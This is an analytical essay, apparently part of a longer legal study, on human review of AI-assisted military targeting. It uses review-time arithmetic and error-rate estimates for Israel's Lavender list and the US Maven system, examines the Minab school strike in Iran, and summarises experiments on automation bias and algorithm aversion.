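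These are totals of listed targets, not of attacks in the legal sense. An air base might be one target or thirty, depending on whether the staff list the base as a whole or each hangar separately.

### Minutes per target

Simple arithmetic connects these volumes with the time available:

review time (in minutes) = reviewers × hours × 60 ÷ targets per day

Suppose 20 people review targets in 12-hour shifts, for a total of 14,400 minutes a day. Each target gets 144 minutes if there are 100 a day, and 14.4 minutes if there are 1,000. The table applies the same assumed staff to the volumes reported for the two armies, because neither has said how many reviewers it had.

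| Targets a day | Minutes for each | Where the volume comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 144 | New targets in Gaza in 2021, according to Kochavi |
| 330 | 44 | Targets struck in Iran, average over 39 days |
| 430 | 33 | Targets struck in Gaza, average over the first 35 days |
| 500 | 29 | Stanley's 96 hours |
| 1,000 | 14 | Targets reportedly selected on the first day in Iran |

These figures are averages. A missile launcher in an open field may take two minutes to review, which leaves more time for a block of flats. The figures are also the total working time available per target, so if two people must study every file, each has half as long. If the 20 reviewers do different jobs, the scarcest specialists have the least time per target. For example, if three of them are lawyers and one of the three must review each target, a lawyer has about 22 minutes per target at 100 targets a day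 and about two minutes at 1,000.

An army needs 84 reviewers working 12 hours a day to spend an hour on each of 1,000 daily targets, which is not many for a large military. Israel's targeting division had several hundred soldiers. If 300 of them had only reviewed targets for 12 hours a day, they could have spent more than eight hours on each of the 430 targets that Israel struck daily in the first five weeks. They didn't all do that, since many must have been searching for new targets and others running the computers. But a high number of targets per day doesn't prove that reviews were short unless the number of reviewers is also known.

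RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* claims that Israeli military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. Sylvia, in a commentary for the same institute, doubted that lawyers could have examined every strike rigorously. In the system that Schmitt and Merriam described, several dozen lawyers advised on targeting in wartime. If 36 lawyers each worked 12 hours a day, they could have spent an hour on each of about 430 targets a day. They would have had no days off and no time for the many other questions that commanders ask their lawyers, so Sylvia's doubt is reasonable. But it depends on a guess about how many lawyers there were, which can't be checked from the number of strikes.

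### When targets arrive faster than people can review them

If each target needs an hour of work, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example can finish 240 a day. If 1,000 arrive in a day, the other 760 must wait, be dropped, or get less than an hour.

Waiting and dropping cause no legal difficulty by themselves, because nothing in the law of armed conflict obliges an attacker to strike a target, but they do have military drawbacks. After a week the backlog is 5,320 targets, and the reviewers would need 22 days to clear it even if no new ones came in. By then many files would be out of date and need a second look, which is more work for the same people.

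Queues become a problem even before the reviewers reach their limit, because work does not arrive evenly. If no targets arrive between nine and ten, the reviewers cannot save that hour for the afternoon, when thirty may arrive at once. How quickly they recover depends on their spare capacity. Suppose a burst brings 24 extra targets. At 80 per cent of capacity, the reviewers can handle 48 more a day than they normally receive, so they clear the burst in half a day. At 99 per cent, they can handle only two or three more a day, so the same burst takes ten days to clear.

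The standard formula for a shared queue shows how steeply waits rise as reviewers near capacity. If targets arrive at random and review times vary around an average of an hour, a target waits about four minutes for one of the 20 reviewers at 80 per cent of capacity, 17 minutes at 90 per cent and 45 minutes at 95 per cent. At 99 per cent, the wait is nearly five hours in the long run. An army that sends a few more suggestions a day to a busy review office may therefore increase delays disproportionately.

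The people in charge will then be tempted to shorten the reviews. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, told Brumfiel that acceleration of this kind leaves reviewers less and less room for judgment. One of Abraham's sources defended the result. He thought an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander, but not on a junior militant, because "in war, there is no time to incriminate every target". ("Incrimination" is the army's word for establishing that a man belongs to an armed group.)

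Giving less time to less important targets makes sense as a way to ration scarce labour, but it fits badly with the duty to verify. How much checking is feasible depends partly on military considerations, and the case for acting before the checks are finished is strongest when the target is dangerous and about to escape. If a person is considered too unimportant to justify an hour of checking, the army loses little by waiting until someone has time to do it.

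The army was also partly responsible for the queue in Gaza. B. said that superiors constantly demanded more targets and "really shouted at us". Another source recalled that because the number of attacks had fallen, he decided on his own to add about 1,200 names to the system that tracked people to their homes.

### The 20 seconds

The best-known claim about review time comes from B, who told Abraham that he would "invest 20 seconds for each target at this stage" and that he did dozens a day. In those seconds he checked that the person Lavender had marked was a man, for example by listening to his voice. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant the program had probably made a mistake. If the voice was a man's, there was permission to bomb him, "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

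The claim concerns only alleged junior militants whom Lavender had marked, though many retellings apply it more broadly. According to the sources, general approval to rely on the program's lists came about two weeks into the war, after officers had checked a sample of its results. B. does not describe how officers examined senior commanders or buildings that Gospel had suggested. For each of the few dozen men on the army's earlier lists, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member and find out where he lived and when he was at home. Fortune noted that it could not verify the sources' accounts.

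The Israeli military rejected the claims in its reply to +972 Magazine and in a longer statement, published as The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). Both restate the rule that an analyst must check every target independently, but B. was describing what he did in practice. Neither statement gives a review time, nor does the IDF's later account of its data tools, as updated in October 2026. An average review time from the army's computer records would be a much stronger answer to B.

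Schmitt instead objects in Articles of War that critics have taken the 20 seconds out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one step in a series. He adds that the time needed depends on the target. A rocket launcher can be verified very quickly, while verifying a person who may be taking part in hostilities, but is not fighting at that moment, takes far more effort. Schmitt also finds reports of analysts accepting whatever the systems produce "especially troubling".

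Schmitt is right that 20 seconds was not all the time spent on a target, since B.'s own account includes a later check on civilian harm. But an engineer who works out how a house will collapse does not learn whether the man inside belongs to Hamas. Schmitt's point answers the criticism only if somebody checked the man's identity again, as the second intelligence officer should under the IDF's procedure. According to Abraham's sources, the check for a male voice was the only human check on the identity of these junior targets. The disagreement is about whether the second officer's check took place, which the total time spent on the strike does not show.

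B.'s numbers are also evidence that volume alone did not force him to work so fast. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, he spent 20 minutes a day in total on this check, while a 12-hour shift would have allowed 12 minutes per name. Other duties may have filled the rest of his day. But he also said that he had "zero added value as a human" and that officers had come to rely on the program because it was usually right. Someone who believes that has little reason to spend 12 minutes on a name, even with few names to check.

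Giving each of the 37,000 names on the list a 20-second glance would take about 206 working hours, which 20 reviewers could complete within a single 12-hour shift. Examining each name for an hour would take the same 20 people 154 days of 12-hour shifts, or 300 reviewers a little over ten days. At the lower end of Mimran's estimate for the old way of producing targets, 60 officer-days each, 300 officers would need about 20 years to produce the list.

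Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that the tools could be a useful starting point if the IDF employed enough analysts to look further into each of the 37,000 people and each location that Gospel recommended. Employing enough analysts for a first look at the people seems to have been feasible, since a few hundred could have spent an hour on each name in less than two weeks. An hour is 180 times as long as 20 seconds, but it might not be adequate for a man known only from his phone records, and it would not cover the later work on his house, his family and the weapon.

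### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The US Army has its own figures on how software affects staffing. For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied how the 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one of the smaller development exercises.

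The soldiers practised the whole sequence: finding possible targets, identifying them, narrowing them down to lawful ones, ranking them and assigning them to firing units. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, as the most efficient in US military history.

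If output stays the same and the staff shrinks to a hundredth, the working time per target also shrinks to a hundredth, but the time people spend examining each target may not shrink as much. Without Maven, soldiers had to collect images from separate sources, match munitions to targets and pass along requests for permission by hand, with chances for error at each step. The software finds and highlights images for the analysts and sends the file from one office to the next. If all the hours saved were clerical, reviewers have as much time as before to judge each target. Probasco's study was meant to explain how the army built the system, and it does not separate clerical time from time spent judging targets. Practice targets also can't show how well 20 people would notice that a family had moved into a building.

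Army leaders hope units will go much further and make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target. If the decisions were made one after another, each would get 3.6 seconds. If all 20 people in the cell worked in parallel, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each of two people if both had to agree. Dismissals make the goal a little less alarming, because wrongly dismissing a target does not kill anyone. But if even 100 of the 1,000 decisions were approvals, the cell would approve as many targets in an hour as the US military could reportedly process in a day before Maven.

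The 1,000 decisions are a goal that no unit has been reported to reach. C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication, reported in August 2024 that the corps could complete what an officer called a "target pass" in under a minute. If the term means handing a target from one part of the force to another, the figure measures how long communication takes, and people may have studied the target for hours beforehand.

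### Review time in Iran

Official remarks about the Iran war are ambiguous in the same way. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that people will always decide what to shoot, but that AI tools can reduce processes that take hours or even days to seconds. His remark, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), does not identify the processes. He could have meant searching for satellite images, or work that lawyers and commanders used to do.

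The accounts of the campaign described above do not report how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, how many people reviewed targets, or how many nominations they rejected. Just Security asks how much scrutiny the first day's targets could realistically have received, but it gives no review time either.

Dividing the first day's working hours by the first day's targets could badly understate the time each target got. The United States chose when to start the war, so planners may have prepared many of those 1,000 targets long before. If 20 reviewers had worked on them for the 60 days before the first strike, each target would have received 14.4 hours of review, compared with 14.4 minutes if the same people had started on the morning of the attack. The published totals don't show which is closer to the truth.

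Early preparation would not remove the need to check targets again before firing, as the missile that hit the school in Minab on that first day showed. It would also help less in the later weeks, because a campaign that strikes more than 13,000 targets in 39 days probably finds many of them after it has begun. Reviewers had only the time available during the fighting to assess those targets.

The share of nominations that reviewers rejected would be useful evidence even when the review time is unknown. Reviewers who examine each nomination properly should reject some, and they should reject more when the software gets worse. Kochavi's remark that Israel attacked half of its new targets in 2021 does not give the rejection rate, because a force can leave an approved target alone for many reasons, including a shortage of aircraft.

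## Checking that each target is what the software says it is

How long a proper review takes depends on what the reviewer has to find out. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the duty to verify into stages, according to where a mistake can occur. Legal qualification means deciding which kinds of people or objects an army may lawfully attack. Classification means deciding whether a particular person or building belongs to one of those kinds. Identification and location establish that the person at a given address is the person on the list. An error at any stage can kill a civilian, even if every other stage was done correctly.

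Soldiers in ordinary combat seldom need both classification and identification. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform can classify him on sight and doesn't need his name. A sniper sent after a particular general only has to recognise him. But when software picks a man out of a database and a second program then searches for him, somebody has to check both the classification and the identification.

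Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers every stage, because otherwise careless work at one stage could undo careful work at another. Planners might study a factory for weeks, correctly find that it makes weapons, and then order the pilots to fly so high that they bomb a similar factory next door. In a similar case in 1999, NATO aircraft struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had mistaken it for a different building. A committee that reviewed the NATO campaign for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor wrote that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct his forces to use their technical means to identify targets properly.

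### What a reviewer would have to look at

Legal qualification usually happens once for a whole class. Commanders and lawyers decide, for example, that every active member of a group's military wing is a lawful target, and they don't reconsider this for each name. Wolf found no sign that software takes part in this decision. To check it, a reviewer would have to read the rule and ask whether it covers cooks, retired fighters or policemen on the Hamas government's payroll. An officer checking one name won't find a mistake in the rule, because a policeman whom the rule wrongly includes will still match it, and the same mistake will recur for every policeman on the list.

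Classification is harder to check because of the evidence that programs use. Sometimes a program might detect the very fact that makes someone a target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. More often it relies on what Wolf calls proxy features, which don't make anyone a target but tend to accompany something that does. A uniform is usually a good proxy, since few civilians wear one. Changing phones often is a poor one, so a program combines it with many others. In an example Wolf made up, a person who shows all ten weak signs has a 90 percent probability of belonging to the group. With one sign missing, the probability might be 80 or 75 percent, depending on the sign. A contrary sign, such as being a woman, could lower it to 0.1 percent.

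To test such a result, a reviewer would have to open the records behind the score and check who was using the phone during the call, whether the man in the chat group is the man listed under that name in the population register, and whether any source outside the program's data places him in the military wing. Wolf thinks it unlikely that a person could retrace a calculation with so many inputs in the time available during a war, and expects reviewers to ask instead whether the result looks right.

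Asking whether a target looks right will catch glaring errors, but it is much less likely to catch the ones Abraham's sources described in *Lavender*. Those included police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of fighters, relatives of fighters, men who shared a fighter's name and nickname, and people using a phone that a fighter had once owned. Most of these people would have had a man's voice and a suspicious-looking file.

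To confirm a target's identity and location, the reviewer needs current evidence, such as a voice on the line, a face on a camera or a drone's view of who entered the building. A phone signal shows only where the phone is, and its owner may have lent it to his brother or left it at his mother's flat. An operator who only glances at the alert could miss this, because the name would be right and the address familiar. Nobody outside the Israeli military knows whether "Where's Daddy?" confirmed who was carrying the phone or only tracked it.

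### Errors on a list of 37,000 names

Abraham's sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent. They said the figure came from a check early in the war, when intelligence staff went through a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had links to Hamas. On a list of 37,000 names, a 10 percent error rate means the program wrongly marked 3,700 people.

The number of them that stay on the list depends on the share of the program's errors that the human reviewer finds, which Wolf calls the detection rate. The table assumes that the reviewer never rejects a real member.

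| Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong names left | Share of the approved list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3,700 | 10% |
| 20% | 2,960 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 370 | 1.1% |

The check that B. described, listening for a man's voice, can find only the errors that involve women. If women accounted for 740 of the 3,700 errors, it would catch at most 20 percent of them. Nobody has published the actual number of women.

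A second officer who also catches 90 percent, and whose oversights are unrelated to the first officer's, would reduce the 370 to 37. If both officers rely on the same mistaken phone records, most of the 370 will remain.

The 3,700 is a rough illustration, because the 10 percent may not hold for the whole list. The staff who judged the sample looked for links to Hamas, a looser standard than membership of its military wing, so the share of people whom the army could not lawfully attack may have been higher. They presumably relied on the army's own intelligence, which also contains errors. The sample was also small enough for chance to matter. If it had 300 names, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

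The error rate also depends on how high a score the army required. In an example with invented numbers, Wolf explains that if a program marks only people who show every sign, 99 in 100 of those it marks may be real members, but it may miss half of all members. Accepting a partial match finds more members but also marks more civilians. The list reached 37,000 at its longest, presumably when the required score was low, so a sample that officers drew at a stricter setting would understate its errors.

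The IDF denies that it had a kill list and says analysts check every person independently. If that is right, 3,700 is an estimate of the mistakes that reached the analysts, and the army could have wrongly approved far fewer people for attack.

"Error rate" can also mean either the share of civilians the program wrongly marks or the share of names on its list that are wrong. Lavender reportedly scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million people. If a program marked 3,700 civilians by mistake, it would be wrong about 0.16 percent of the civilians in Gaza. It could therefore classify more than 99.8 percent of civilians correctly and still be wrong about one in ten names on its list. Anyone told that such a program is "99.8 percent accurate" should ask whether that is a percentage of all civilians or of the names on the list.

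### How information ages

A check that was correct when made can be out of date by the time of the strike. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that hours often passed in Gaza between the last check on a target and the strike. Suppose that one in ten of the men still at home leaves each hour. After three hours, 73 percent of the men whom officers had located at home would still be there, and after six hours about half would. Other people also come and go, so the estimate of civilians nearby becomes outdated too.

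Facts in a target file go out of date at different speeds. A man's recorded location may stay accurate for minutes, the list of people living in a house for weeks, and the layout of a building for years. A single approval date on the file doesn't show these differences. A reviewer needs a date for each fact the attack depends on, and needs to know whether anyone has rechecked it since.

The signs that a program looks for can also become unreliable. One of the features in Sariel's book was a frequent change of address, but the war has driven most of Gaza's people from their homes. A program that had learned this sign from earlier records would raise families' scores for fleeing, unless somebody retrained it or dropped the feature. Wolf describes a related problem with training data in which the fighters mostly come from one ethnic group and the civilians from another. The program may learn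 to treat ethnicity as a sign of being a fighter, and then mark civilians as fighters in a town where everyone belongs to the first group. Outsiders don't know how the IDF dealt with such problems.

The New York Times also reported that verification varied between Israeli units. This could make a large difference. If two units received the same list of 1,000 names, 100 of them civilians listed by mistake, a unit that caught 90 percent of the errors would leave ten civilians on its list, while one that caught 20 percent would leave 80.

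The law allows units to check targets differently only because their circumstances differ, since what is feasible for a headquarters with drones to spare may not be feasible for a brigade under fire. If two units had similar equipment and time, the stricter unit's practice is good evidence of what the other could have done. Because practice varies between units, neither the IDF's written procedure nor the account of one officer, such as B., can be assumed to describe the whole army.

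### The school in Minab

The deadliest known verification failure of the Iran war involved the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, where the information about the building was about ten years out of date. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been inside the base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the school from the base first appears between 2013 and 2016.

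Anyone who looked again after that could have seen the change. A Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the site got separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016 and that a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes a local business listing and a website with dozens of photographs of the children.

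The war began on the morning of 28 February 2026, while pupils were in class. The school announced it was closing, and many parents later said they had half an hour or less to reach it. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, collected accounts from survivors. A teacher said the first missile struck at about 11.16 and a second less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff moved some pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area.

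Airwars has identified 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same two figures and found that a US air strike hit the school with two cruise missiles, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Earlier reports gave higher totals of 168 and 175. In April the local prosecutor lowered the Iranian count from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child.

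Press accounts of the US inquiry agree that the military relied on outdated information about the site. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* cites a March report in the New York Times that officers at Central Command made the strike coordinates from outdated data. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still listed the school site as an IRGC facility. A US official told the Associated Press, in a video on Dailymotion, that an analyst had identified the building as a school years before, but that the information did not become widely known across the intelligence and military agencies.

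In Wolf's terms, this was an error of classification. An IRGC naval base is an obvious military objective, so the legal qualification was sound. The missiles apparently hit the building that the planners had chosen, so the location was also right. In Belgrade, by contrast, the location was wrong. Neither more precise weapons nor a second officer reading the same record would have saved the school.

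The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three sources who told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets had built-in alerts about old intelligence and that, for the sake of "expediency", people disregarded repeated warnings to verify it again. If this is correct, it matters a great deal for the duty to do everything feasible to verify targets, because an attacker can't easily claim that nobody had reason to look again when the planning software was displaying alerts about the age of the data.

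The attacker could still argue that there was too much to check. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that hundreds of new locations were added to lists of potential targets in the weeks before the war, and that some of the intelligence was years old. Bloomberg's sources said specialists in civilian harm never assessed the school site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

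But finding this particular mistake required little work. Half an hour is enough to compare a recent satellite image with a public map, so checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or just over four days for ten people working 12-hour shifts. The United States chose the date of its attack, and a fixed site such as this one was not going to move.

The Pentagon has been slow to publish its findings. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official quoted in a CNN report carried by the US television station KEYT said the later delay came from a need to look further, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers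 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites a mid-October Bloomberg story that the report had been all but finished for months and that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted it held until after the November elections. By 23 October the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

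EconoTimes reports that the UN mission has found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime, specifically an attack directed at a civilian object. That is a graver charge than the failure to take precautions that Human Rights Watch alleged in March. The crime is usually read as requiring that the attacker meant to strike a civilian object, but the leaks from the US inquiry describe people who thought they were striking a base. The reported warnings could also matter, since ignoring them is worse than never having had them, though lawyers would disagree about whether ignoring them amounts to intent.

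### The part that AI played in Minab

The first detailed reports played down the role of AI. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the operation told Semafor that people had overlooked clear signs of a school (Newser, *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike*, 2026). Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to the software. Its sources said that Maven included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that preparing lists of proposed targets now took minutes instead of hours.

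These accounts are fairly consistent. People had failed to correct the record years earlier, Maven put the site on a list for the opening day, and people acted on the list. The headline of *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) goes too far, since the article also names outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes. Nobody has reported that software ordered or launched the strike.

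David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, as that is how the US system is supposed to work. But verification depends on what that person looked at before deciding, and the public doesn't know whether he or she saw the alerts, or any image of the site from the past ten years.

It is also unclear whether the school would have been hit without Maven. US officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for years, so the site may have been on an older list from when it was part of the base. In that case, planners working by hand could have made the same mistake, although they might have had longer to notice it. If Maven instead picked the site out of a database that no targeteer had worked on for years, the software did more to cause the strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026)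 reports that senior officials have said Maven helped identify the highest-priority targets in Iran and choose the weapons for them, but those officials were describing the campaign as a whole.

Software might also have caught the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts hope an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps would flag anomalies for people to examine. Checking a stale record requires a source outside the military's own records, and this comparison would provide one. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported in September that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. There is no public information on how well the new checks work.

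### What a known error rate changes

Once an army has measured how often a list is wrong, the error rate affects what it must do about each name. Wolf reaches this result by treating a precaution as feasible, and therefore obligatory, when its humanitarian benefits (chiefly the civilians it spares) outweigh its military disadvantages (such as delay, extra staff and real targets that reviewers reject by mistake). The benefits depend on the error rate. Halving the errors on a list where 20 names in a hundred are wrong spares ten people per hundred names. On a list where one name in a hundred is wrong, the same measure spares one person per two hundred names, and the army might reasonably decide that the disadvantages are greater.

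The same test can be applied to the figures reported for Lavender. Suppose an hour's work on each name would catch 90 percent of the errors. At a 10 percent error rate, officers would remove a wrongly listed person for about every 11 hours of work. At 1 percent, it would take them 111 hours. Eleven hours of an officer's time is little compared with a life, especially if the army plans to bomb the man at home with his family. On these assumptions, it is hard to see why the check would not be feasible, unless the delay itself was dangerous.

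Measuring the error rate is therefore a precaution. Wolf puts it first because an army that doesn't know the rate can't judge which other precautions are worth taking. Wolf adds that if the rate is extremely high and reviewers don't correct the errors, using the method at all may amount to an indiscriminate attack.

An army can reasonably argue, up to a point, that a list that is right nine times in ten is good evidence about every man on it. Commanders have always relied on informants who are sometimes wrong, and the law sets no percentage. But the Israeli officers whom Schmitt and Merriam interviewed said that, outside emergencies, they needed several sources to verify a target, and a list is one source even if its accuracy is known. For every name, the officer faces the same one-in-ten chance of error, and only information about the man himself can show whether he was listed by mistake.

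A measured error rate also changes what the commander knows. Before the sample, he might honestly have believed that nearly every name was right. Afterwards, he knows that approving 1,000 names without a further check means approving attacks on about 100 people who should not be on the list, even though he can't tell which ones. The reasonably well-informed person in the *Galić* test would also know this.

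Error rates for human analysts would help with the comparison, but armies rarely publish them. The best-known figures are from early tests of Maven. Just Security reports that the system correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts, and that its rate fell to 30 percent in snow. Air Force Times traces similar numbers to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. These figures are too old to show how Maven performed in 2026. A single percentage also doesn't separate missed tanks from tractors mistaken for tanks, and the second error is far more dangerous to civilians. Recognising objects in pictures is also only part of verification. In Minab, the difficulty was knowing what the building was used for.

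A bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in 2026 would require proof that AI systems for the use of force make no more errors than trained human operators. Wolf sees no inherent reason why software should do worse than people, and some systems may well meet this standard. Meeting it would justify using the software in place of an analyst's first judgment, but a second check would still be needed, since the IDF's procedure requires one for an analyst's work too.

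Knowing where the errors come from is also more useful than knowing the average. If the Lavender sample had shown that half the mistakes involved phones that had changed hands, officers could have checked who was using each listed person's phone. At five minutes a name, 300 reviewers would have finished all 37,000 names in one 12-hour shift.

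## How well people catch software errors under time pressure

Checking who uses each phone would remove mistakes only if officers were willing to overrule the software. Critics of AI targeting often doubt they would be, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without adequate checking. Experiments give mixed results. In one, people switched from their own answer to a robot's random one about two times in three. In others, soldiers ignored the software or trusted it less than they trusted human analysts. Much seems to depend on whether people can see the right answer for themselves.

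### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point sorted aircraft into friendly and enemy by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. The cadet gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then keep or change the answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same test in 2022.

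To measure automation bias, the researchers counted how often people switched to a wrong answer that the AI had recommended. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a visual guide. Cadets made this mistake in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials in which the AI's advice was correct, about half the total, where the mistake was impossible. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

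Even these figures include people who had already chosen the same wrong answer and so had nothing to change. During practice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time and the public 52 percent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate, roughly one in nine cadets and one in three members of the public who started with the right answer gave it up.

The researchers suggest that military training and teaching about AI explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not test this. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, but their advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Cadets sensibly changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5 percent against 4.6). Whether the adviser was a machine or a human made almost no difference to them.

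*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the larger experiment from which the public sample came, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with some background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants also switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and hid the aircraft more heavily, so the result doesn't show the effect of time pressure alone. Horowitz and Kahn did not set out to test that effect, because they thought earlier research had already established that time pressure increases reliance on automation.

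The task resembles the work of an air defence operator, or of an analyst deciding whether an object in a drone picture is a launcher or a lorry. It is a poor model of reviewing a name from Lavender, because no picture shows whether a man belongs to Hamas's military wing. Participants also gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an Israeli analyst starts from the program's suggestion. Because participants had their own answer to compare with the advice, the experiment may overstate how independent people would be in a targeting office.

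### When there is nothing to check

People did far worse in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants then saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked as enemy and half as civilian. One image reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

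When the robot disagreed, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3 percent of the time. Their first answers had been right in 72.1 percent of all trials in the first experiment and 65.0 percent in the second. After the robot disagreed, accuracy was 53.8 percent in the first experiment and 41.3 percent in the second, which was worse than chance. The robot's advice was random and most first answers were right, so people who changed their answers usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

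Participants could take as long as they liked to decide, so haste cannot explain this. Uncertainty is a better explanation. Those who gave in had rated their confidence in their first answer at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who held out. The robot had told everyone at the start that it could make mistakes. Participants were somewhat more reluctant to change their minds when they had first identified civilians, so they probably took the stakes seriously.

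Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble military procedure, and the participants were students and people recruited online. A real analyst can normally go back to the intelligence, as the IDF's procedure requires. But an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name without opening the file is in much the same position as the participants, because he has only a vague impression to weigh against the software's definite suggestion and may never find out which was right.

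### Soldiers who distrust the software

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. The most realistic evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system.

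*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap was widest when participants expected high civilian harm, and it disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. Shereshevsky warns against relying too heavily on a single study, but notes that many legal writers have assumed automation bias in targeting without any experimental evidence.

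This is the best available evidence against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a program suggests, but the reported results concern how willing people were to approve a strike, not whether they could tell a sound suggestion from a mistaken one. An officer who is wary of software may approve fewer of its targets and still approve the wrong ones. More detail helps if he can use it to test the suggestion, but three plausible facts about the wrong man might reassure him just as well. Study participants also don't have superiors demanding more targets, whereas B. said he did.

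An Australian experiment shows that ignoring software has drawbacks too. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets 12 clips of about 20 seconds and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips had labels of the kind that object-recognition software produces, some of them wrong. The cadets' decisions showed no statistically significant difference whether the labels were right, wrong or absent. With only 81 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and the researchers had warned the cadets that labels might be inaccurate.

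Neither the wrong labels nor the correct ones had a measurable effect on how well the cadets chose, even though the cadets could have used the help. In one series of clips, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. If the statistical model is a standard logit, its estimates for the sharper footage imply that cadets chose correctly about 93 percent of the time when the person carried a rifle, but only about 29 percent of the time when the person carried a camera, which means they usually shot the person with the camera.

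The West Point study also reports a high rate of algorithm aversion, at 44.4 percent of trials for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. These rates probably overstate how often people distrusted the AI. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so taken at face value, the rates would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of good advice. Most of those people had probably already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own first answer.

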